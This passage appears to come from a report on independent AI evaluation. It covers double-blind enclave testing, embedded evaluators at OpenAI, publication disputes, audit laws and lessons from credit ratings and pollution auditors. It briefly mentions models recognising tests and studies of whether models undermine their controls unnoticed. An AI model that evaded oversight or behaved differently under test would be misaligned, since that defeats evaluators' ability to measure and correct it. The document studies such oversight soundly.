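Google and its partners implemented only part of the design. Gemini relies on some of Google's private software components, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or have the enclave check all of it against the approved list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to confirm what its hash stood for, because Google's build process uses private signing keys.

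Another weakness of the attestation was that Google's own services signed and verified the report. An enclave generally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, so AVERI had to place some trust in the company it was hiding its questions from. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent verification service, would reduce the problem.

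The pilot showed that the procedure can run, but no score was published, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model is. The procedure also doesn't show that the weights in the enclave are the ones used in the public product. A separate identity test would be needed to establish that. A model can still recognise a test inside an enclave, because it has to read the questions to answer them.

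The main benefit is that an evaluator can reuse the same questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, according to Trask and colleagues, and larger models will need many linked enclaves instead of one.

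### Evaluators inside the company

A double-blind test lets an evaluator measure a model without exposing secrets, but it reveals nothing about how the company behaves. To study that behavior, some evaluators now work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators. Leaders of several companies called for this arrangement in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee-like access".

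Later that month, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for such work. More than 100 people signed it, including some who run evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies accepted the terms. The table compares the conditions with the terms since announced by Transluce and Apollo Research, two of the four organisations OpenAI chose.

| The Forum's condition | Announced terms at OpenAI |
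|---|---|
| Evaluators have no owner, significant business or results-based reward from the developer, and keep full editorial control | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace; it controls its report, subject to redactions |
| Several organisations take part and can say where they disagree | OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Evaluators publish their findings, methods and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and for narrow reasons | Both can publish their terms and say if redactions affected their conclusions, but OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
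| Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues | Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee |
| Evaluators have the access of a senior employee doing similar work, including private talks with staff | Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides; Apollo can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |

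Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. For its six-week review, it can test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction given the risks of internal use. The safety committee of OpenAI's board, which has authority over the company, will get the full report, including those results.

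Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If a test is missing from the report, readers will be able to check whether Transluce never asked for the access needed for it or OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way, according to the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

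This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge. It also lets the company keep an unwelcome statement out of the report unless Apollo finds other evidence, which makes interviews a weaker source of bad news. Apollo can still use what it hears to decide which records to request, so the interviews may be more useful as leads than as evidence.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety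 Pilot* reported that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding because of the limits on its access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

METR's part goes further in that it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and test intermediate versions of the model. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

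METR will also publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic. Anthropic's promise of employee-like access is closer to the Forum's fifth condition than OpenAI's terms are. Whether the access meets that condition will depend on details such as which messages METR can read and who can refuse a request.

### The dispute over publication

The most contentious terms usually concern publication, because they determine what everyone else learns. The contract extracts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and treated both the assessors' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An assessor might therefore not have been free to tell readers about the restrictions. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but it could also use this right of approval to delay or block an unwelcome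 finding.

The 2026 pilots are an improvement. Transluce and Apollo can describe their terms, and Apollo says OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms now differ from the Forum's letter mostly in the reasons they allow for redaction. The Forum would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement also allows redaction of "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns.

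*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak or a hole in the company's security, since early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor or that it broke a promise, because nobody can exploit that and customers may want to know before they buy. An agreement can therefore allow a fixed delay for findings that attackers could use and none for the rest.

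### What laws and pledges require

Under all these agreements, the developer chooses its evaluators and can decline to renew. A law can take away some of that power. American regulators got an explanation from Volkswagen because they could refuse to let it sell new cars, but AI evaluators have no comparable power over developers.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a general duty to give outside evaluators access. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to test internally and to have qualified independent evaluators test as well. The developer appoints the evaluators. It can skip outside testing if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. The developer sends the detailed report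 to the EU's AI Office. It publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so most readers will still depend on what the company chooses to release.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from January 2028 of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The threshold spares small companies the expense, but it could exclude one with a very capable model. Annual audits may also be too infrequent to keep up, because a developer can release several models in a year. The FRONTIER Act is a proposed U.S. federal law, so it gives evaluators no access unless Congress passes it.

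The value of an audit law depends largely on whether the developer can pick and replace its auditor, whether the auditor can demand records or has to accept what the company offers, and whether the public sees the findings or only learns that an audit took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that researchers still find it very hard to design tests that reliably measure what they want to measure. Legal access to a company's records would not solve that problem.

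The White House's accord with AI companies has the nearest deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. By January 31, they are supposed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls and to aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. None of the published commitments sets a date for finishing an audit, lists what the auditor must see or requires anyone to publish the result.

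A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract for a very narrow audit. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already presents its embedded pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The pilot may well be useful, but this shows how freely companies can define an audit under the accord. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which also leaves the decision to the developer.

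### Terms to settle before starting

An evaluator has most bargaining power before the work begins, when the developer still wants an announcement or has a deadline to meet. The Forum's AEF-1 standard is a possible starting point, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. These are the points to settle in writing:

- The claims or questions to test, and who can change them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly.
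- The dates and model versions covered, and whether the evaluator can follow evidence that leads outside them.
- The rule for selecting records. "Every transcript from July that mentions this server" is better than "relevant transcripts", because someone else can check whether the developer followed it. The evaluator should also ask for a second source to compare with the first.
- The exact access to models, including raw reasoning, versions without filters, retraining and limits on the number of requests.
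- Time to retest the final version after any fixes, with the settings customers will get.
- Which employees the evaluator can talk to, whether a manager will be present, and whether the report can use what they say.
- The grounds on which the developer can reject a member of the evaluator's team. Security problems and conflicts of interest are reasonable grounds, but past criticism of the company isn't.
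- Who can see the evaluator's questions, how long the developer can keep them, and a ban on training with them.
- How the evaluator will handle customers' data, and which details the developer will remove first.
- The permitted reasons for redaction, a deadline for requesting it, and someone other than the developer to settle disputes. The evaluator should be able to mark each redaction and say whether it weakens a conclusion.
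- A publication date that doesn't depend on the developer's approval, with a fixed delay for findings that attackers could use.
- Who receives findings about models that the company never releases. If the public can't see them, a regulator or an independent board committee should.
- Who pays for staff, computing and travel, with no payment that depends on the findings.
- The right to publish the agreement itself, a list of refused requests and, if the developer ends the work early, the fact that it did so.

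## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

AI companies choose most of the evaluators they let inside. They also pay some of them, and give others free computing or access that the evaluators could not buy. For half a century, credit rating agencies have depended on the companies they rate, and economists have measured some of the effects.

### From selling manuals to charging borrowers

John Moody published the first credit ratings in April 1909, in a manual on railroad bonds that he sold to investors. No law required anyone to use the ratings. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that bond yields still moved in response, so investors evidently learned something from them.

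In the early 1970s the large credit rating agencies began to charge issuers, the borrowers whose bonds they rated. *How do the rating agencies earn their living?* gives two leading explanations for the switch, neither definitive. The first is that photocopiers had become common, so investors could copy a ratings manual instead of buying one. The second is that issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to banks and insurers, whose regulators had tied their rules to credit ratings. Issuers therefore had a reason to pay for a rating even if no investor would.

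Copying is still a problem for rating agencies that investors pay. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between these agencies and those that issuers pay. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but can't take over the market, partly because other investors benefit from the ratings without paying.

### What changed when issuers paid

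Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

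The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up by one category. The rise cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods should have raised ratings on the other bonds too.

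A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. Issuers may have shared more private information once they were paying, and S&P's earlier grades may have been too low. The higher ratings could partly reflect better information and partly a tendency to give clients the benefit of the doubt.

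Competition between issuer-paid agencies seems to have made matters worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, ratings at Moody's and S&P rose, matched market yields less closely and predicted default less well. The finding on higher ratings is disputed, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Still, agencies competing for issuers who want high ratings have an incentive to offer them.

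### The mortgage ratings

The best-known failure of issuer-pays involved mortgage securities, bonds that pay investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. A bank divides each pool of loans into slices. The lowest slices absorb the first losses, so the top slice can be fairly safe even if many of the loans are not. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest grade, triple-A, to 9,029 of these securities, more than 30 every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to a statement at a 2010 Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. At the time of the hearing, only four American corporations had a triple-A rating from Moody's.

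A security can be downgraded without defaulting. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed the payments on these securities to the end of 2013 and found that the triple-A ones "did ok", with average losses below 6%. That is much better than one would expect from the 83% figure, but still poor for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk of loss.

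Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, defended the agency before a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, McDaniel and Yoshizawa (2010) said that Moody's had warned about looser lending since 2003 and had demanded more protection for investors each year. By 2006, a triple-A bond would lose money only if more than half the loans in its pool defaulted and recovered only half the homes' appraised value. Like most regulators and investors, Moody's had not foreseen how far and how fast house prices would fall.

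The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, blamed flawed credit ratings on both bad models and pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings. The models drew on years when most borrowers had repaid, and they gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp national fall in house prices. Moody's had no model specifically for subprime loans, which go to people with weak credit histories, until late 2006, when it had already rated thousands of subprime securities.

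An agency that investors paid might have made the same forecasting mistake. Three pieces of evidence suggest that payment mattered as well:

- Froeba (2010), a former Moody's executive, testified that analysts there, and even whole groups of them, lost their jobs for identifying risks and describing them accurately. This is one person's account, but it describes events inside the company.
- Ratings of complex securities brought in most of the growth when the three largest agencies' combined revenue doubled to more than $6 billion a year between 2002 and 2007, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The agencies could have afforded better models sooner.
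- John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. The teams belonged to the same agency, so a failure of foresight that everybody shared can't explain the difference.

The effects of payment and model error are hard to separate completely, because an agency that earns more from lenient ratings has less reason to look for mistakes in a lenient model. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings, but the settlements don't establish how much each cause contributed.

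McDaniel also argued that having investors pay for ratings would be no better than having issuers pay. An investor who already owns a bond gains if its rating goes up, and one who is betting against it gains if the rating falls. Rules can also make investors want high ratings, as issuers do. American banks, for example, had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB security as against a triple-A one. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* concludes that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did.

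### How honest ratings can mislead

An issuer can benefit from choosing its rater even if every rater is honest. Suppose a product is borderline, and each rater has a 0.3 chance of giving it the top grade, because raters weigh the evidence differently. An issuer who consults one rater gets a top grade 30% of the time. An issuer who consults three and publishes only the best result gets one with probability

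1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

With five raters, the figure is 83%. This practice is called rating shopping. The published grades are too high, even though nobody has lied and each rater's record would look normal.

How much shopping for ratings misleads readers depends on who controls publication. Suppose half of all products are good, and each rater gives the top grade to a good product with probability 0.9 and to a bad one with probability 0.3. Suppose also that raters make their mistakes independently. If every company uses a single rater and publishes the result, 75% of products with a top grade are good. If every company consults three raters and publishes only the best grade, that falls to 60%. But if companies have to publish all three grades, 96% of products with three top grades are good.

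In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) looked for signs of ratings shopping in complex mortgage securities. Slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. Shopping would produce this pattern, since the issuer may have left out a second rating it didn't like. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the slices with one rating may have been riskier for other reasons.

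AI companies can shop for favorable results in similar ways. Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena, which let it choose among versions of a model instead of among raters, with much the same effect on the published score. A developer could also commission four evaluators and mention only two of them in its system card. Readers could detect this if evaluators publicly registered each assessment before starting it, because they could then see which reports were missing.

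When developers shop among evaluators, an evaluator that gives fewer top grades will have its work published less often and will probably win fewer contracts. Over several years, lenient evaluators may grow and strict ones shrink, even if none changes a verdict to please a client.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules required auditors to hold a licence, which they could lose for a false report, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some were probably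 not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and earn a small profit.
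3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from hiring more honest people.

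Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for those plants, so an accurate report was riskiest for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimated fall in average pollution shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme values, because it depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system.

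Nobody can say for certain which of the four parts caused the results, because the sample was too small to test each one separately and every plant in the new system got all of them. Some evidence supports accuracy pay, which began a year after the rest. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system just when the new pay began. The evidence for the repeated measurements is weaker. Auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks.

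Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Higher pay without checks leaves room for bribes. Checks alone are weak if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency keeps bringing in business. Random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it is not a result of the experiment.

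AI evaluators could copy some of this. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same model version, without telling the first team which ones. That would work well for a claim such as "the agent deletes files in 2% of these tasks". It would work less well for a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate, because a second opinion wouldn't establish whether the first was right. Paying evaluators for agreement on such questions would reward them for guessing what their colleagues will say.

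### Competition from a rater with different customers

Although Fitch's growth suggests that another rater paid by issuers can lower standards, a rater paid by investors may raise them. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, charged investors instead of issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Xia attributes this to S&P having more reason to worry about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with those of an agency the issuer hadn't paid.

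Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Egan-Jones also gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds that insurance companies usually buy, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022). Insurers could use its ratings to calculate how much capital to hold, so a generous rating let them earn a higher yield without holding more capital.

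This is an argument for having evaluators with different sources of income assess the same AI company. A group funded by donations may be no more accurate than a commercial tester, but comparing their findings makes it easier to notice if the commercial tester was lenient.

### Why UL did better than Moody's

Consumer Reports takes no money from the manufacturers whose products it tests, so they can't pressure it by threatening to withdraw funding. It refuses advertising and free samples, and members pay for most of its testing. Because it relies on members, it has to choose subjects that interest many people. Millions of households buy washing machines, but few would subscribe to a detailed review of how an AI company secures its model weights.

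UL, however, depends on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests, much as Moody's does on fees from issuers. UL's mark has still kept its reputation for more than a century. Several differences between the two probably help explain why.

Fire insurers financed UL's early work in the 1890s, and they wanted strict tests because they paid for fire damage. UL also tests products against detailed published standards, so a manufacturer gains less by looking for a lenient laboratory. If a standard says that a cable must survive a certain voltage for a minute, two competent laboratories should agree on whether it passes. Forecasts of house prices depend more on judgment, so an evaluator has much more room to be optimistic.

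UL's inspectors also visit factories without warning to check that the goods on the production line match the sample that passed. A faulty heater may start a fire within months, and investigators can often trace the fire to the product, whereas a bad mortgage rating can go unnoticed while house prices keep rising. UL's income comes from many manufacturers, so losing one hardly matters. The income from mortgage ratings came from a few investment banks that kept bringing new deals.

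Manufacturers' fees may still affect UL. The comparison rests on the absence of a disaster like that of 2007, and a laboratory could pass some products too easily for years without causing one. But the comparison suggests that fees do least harm where the test has a fixed standard, mistakes soon become obvious and no client is indispensable. AI evaluation usually lacks all three conditions, because its standards are new, a mistaken verdict about a rare catastrophe may never be exposed, and only a handful of companies make the most capable models.

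### What counts as payment for an AI evaluator

An AI developer can reward an evaluator without paying it. Early access to a new model lets a small organisation publish on launch day, when journalists are interested. API credits cover one of the largest costs of testing. A researcher may hope for a job at the company, at a salary that no non-profit can match. These rewards can influence a report even if nobody mentions them.

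An evaluator with one main partner is in a weaker position than one with several, even if neither takes a fee, because losing one developer would end more of its work. As an invented example, suppose a harsh report raises the chance that a developer will not invite the evaluator back from 10% to 40%. If that developer accounts for all of the evaluator's work, the share of work it can expect to lose rises by 30 percentage points. If it works equally with four developers, the share rises by 7.5 points.

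Evaluators' policies on all this vary:

- METR takes no payment from companies for its independent assessments but accepts API credits, which in the OpenAI investigation were worth about as much as a whole limited audit costs.
- AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, MINT Research reports, but accepts API credits from six of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, lists its donors, who include charitable funders, an AI insurance company and several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money.
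- Apollo Research's move into safety products means that its future customers could include companies that it also evaluates.
- FAR.AI, a non-profit, charges developers. It explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it does so to avoid subsidising private companies, and it says it has strict independence safeguards.
- Arena sells evaluation services to developers whose models it also ranks.

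FAR.AI has a point that when a rich company gets a free evaluation, donors pay for something the company could easily afford and that may help it sell its product. But a fee gives the company something to withhold next time. AVERI's policy deals with the most obvious conflict and leaves some smaller ones. For example, an employee of a frontier company who donates to AVERI may own shares in that company, and a developer's credits are worth less to an evaluator that loses access to the developer's best models.

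METR admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced how it drafted its OpenAI report, but it stands by the conclusions. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR wanted to protect its working relationships and to avoid discouraging companies from sharing information about serious incidents that they may not be legally required to disclose.

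That is a public-spirited reason, and it may well be right. A harsher report could have led the next company to keep an incident secret. But someone reading one report can't tell how much the authors toned it down to get the next one. An evaluator in this position could have its investigators write the findings and other staff, who don't read the draft, manage relations with the company.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

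FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch released it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. The funding became public in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's role.

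Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI earlier, and that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that customers could buy. It scored about 10%, but it was a different model from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test. Still, a developer could gain from seeing the problems even if it never trained on them. Unlike competitors without the problems, it could collect more training material on the same branches of mathematics, or test several versions and announce the one that did best.

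Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of 300 problems so that it could compare scores on those 50 with scores on the other 250. This check is sensible but weak, because for a model that scores about 25%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two groups. A smaller unfair advantage would probably go unnoticed.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* now mentions its partnership with OpenAI on FrontierMath. Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google. The main problem with FrontierMath, more than OpenAI's payment, was that OpenAI got the questions and that readers and contributors did not know about the arrangement. A funder can pay for a benchmark without seeing it, and the contract can require disclosure of the funding from the first day.

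### Letting companies pay but not choose

Even if developers pay for evaluation, someone else could choose the evaluator. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". He is most confident that the field needs some explicit policy, because without one it may come to rely on money from the companies being audited and settle for weak standards, as he thinks financial auditing did.

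The Gujarat experiment supports the idea, but the researchers raised the central pool themselves, so they didn't test one that factories had to pay into. A voluntary AI pool would be fragile because its largest contributor could leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy, set several years ahead, would remove that threat.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could all take the same measurements. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and a group that specialises in biological risks can't replace one that studies deception. The pool's managers could draw at random from the two or three that are qualified for each task, and let a developer object only on stated grounds such as a conflict of interest. The managers would also need protection from industry pressure, or companies would try to influence them instead of the evaluators.

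Brundage also proposes an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect financial auditors. Such a body could fine a careless evaluator or take away its accreditation. Its inspections would serve the same purpose as the repeated measurements in Gujarat. The power to punish bad audits does little without such checks. The Gujarat regulator could already remove auditors' licences before the experiment, and false reports were common anyway.

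Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes Illinois's audit law as the first of its kind in any American state. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors will check whether companies follow their own published safety frameworks. Developers will commission these audits. Unless later rules change this, the arrangement is close to the one in Gujarat, where 29% of reports were false, and it is weaker in one further respect because each company writes the standard it has to meet.

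Governments can pay for evaluation out of taxes, as Britain does with the AI Security Institute. The institute doesn't need contracts from developers, but it still depends on them for early access to their models, so it still has a reason to please them. Ministers may also want AI companies to invest in their country, and a change of government can change the institute's priorities.

Insurers could also pay for evaluations. The Decoder reports that insurers and business customers could require AI companies to undergo audits even if the law doesn't. An insurer that covers the damage from a faulty AI agent loses money if it trusts a lenient evaluator, just as fire insurers lost money on dangerous wiring. The insurer could hire its own evaluator and charge a higher premium to a developer that refused access.

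This works only for losses that the insurer bears. A policy might pay up to $50 million when an agent deletes a customer's records, but no insurer could pay for a pandemic that a model helped to cause, so insurers have little reason to fund tests for that risk. Insurers also don't always want strict verdicts, as the ratings from Egan-Jones suggest. If a regulator let insurers hold less capital against AI systems with good safety grades, they would have a reason to prefer generous evaluators, just as lower capital requirements once gave them a reason to prefer generous bond ratings.

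Evaluators can't set up a levy or an insurance market on their own, but they can publish figures that help readers judge how independent they are of developers. The most useful are the percentage of income from each developer, the value of credits and other free services, any shares that staff own in AI companies, and the number of staff who have moved to or from a developer in the past few years. Evaluators can also list every assessment they have begun for a developer, including those that never led to a published report.

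## How ratings come to be believed

Knowing who paid for a rating helps readers look for bias, but it doesn't tell them whether the rating is right. Few can check for themselves; a parent can't crash-test a car, for example. They may believe a rater because its earlier ratings proved accurate, because other people can repeat its tests, or because it has criticised powerful companies and corrected its own mistakes. They may also believe it because a government has recognised it, though that is a weak reason on its own.

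### How to read a default table

Credit rating agencies publish how many borrowers in each grade went on to default, which means missing a payment or pressing lenders to accept less than they were promised. The figures below come from S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025). The percentages are averages since 1981 and, except for CCC/C, cover only companies with exactly that grade. The last two columns cover the whole category, so A includes A+ and A−.

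| Grade | Default within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Companies in January 2020 | Defaults by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% | 8 | 0 |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.33% | 0.83% | 324 | 0 |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.13% | 1,431 | 0 |
| BBB | 0.13% | 1.09% | 2.50% | 1,823 | 10 |
| BB | 0.44% | 5.05% | 9.33% | 1,283 | 43 |
| B | 2.69% | 14.69% | 21.04% | 2,056 | 222 |
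| CCC/C | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% | 236 | 151 |

Default rates should rise with each step down the table, and they do, except at the top. AAA companies defaulted within five years about as often as AA companies, and more often than AA+ companies (0.13%). Very few companies have ever had an AAA rating, so a few defaults can change the order.

None of the eight AAA companies defaulted after January 2020, but a sample that small rules out only default rates above 31%. The 1,431 A-rated companies provide more evidence. At the long-run rate, five or six of them should have defaulted, and none did. The agency may have become better at rating companies, but governments and central banks also supported companies through the pandemic. Defaults come in waves, so five good years are much weaker evidence than the number of companies suggests.

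S&P Global measures how well its grades rank borrowers by default risk with a Gini ratio, which is 0% if the grades rank borrowers no better than chance and 100% if every borrower that defaulted was graded below every one that didn't. The long-run average is 82.9% over one year and 71.7% over five. Default rates in the latest edition are similar to those in the one before. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) reports a five-year default rate of 2.31% for BBB−, compared with 2.40% a year earlier.

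A rater could rank borrowers perfectly and still be too generous to all of them. To detect this, readers can compare the same grade across different kinds of bond. *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) did this with Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, 0.51% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 26.97% of A-rated structured securities, a category that includes the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. A-rated structured securities therefore defaulted about 50 times as often as corporate bonds with the same grade. Cornaggia and her colleagues think conflicts of interest are the most likely explanation, because the most generous grades went to the bonds that earned the agencies the most.

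Nobody could have found this in the S&P table, which leaves out structured securities, so readers need to check what a table covers. S&P counts a default against a company's earlier grade even if it has since withdrawn the rating, so it can't improve its record by dropping a failing company. But the table also leaves out ratings based only on public information. It is therefore no evidence that such ratings work, and most outside ratings of AI companies are based only on public information.

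### Do crash tests predict injuries?

Car safety raters can check their scores against police and hospital records. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crashes new cars in laboratories and awards them up to five stars. In *Developments in car crash safety*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues examined Swedish records that included 202,360 two-car crashes. The risk of fatal injury was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 16 percentage points, and the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower.

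Newer cars are safer for many reasons, so the stars may not account for the whole difference. An earlier study, *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared the two cars in each collision. It found cars with three or four stars about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, but it warned that the link might not hold for individual models. Among 1,259 people in British crashes similar to the laboratory tests, better ratings had no statistically significant effect on deaths or serious injuries, though a sample of that size could easily miss a reduction of a fifth.

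The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has checked its ratings against driver deaths. Its *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. All the cars had side airbags, so airbags alone can't explain the gap.

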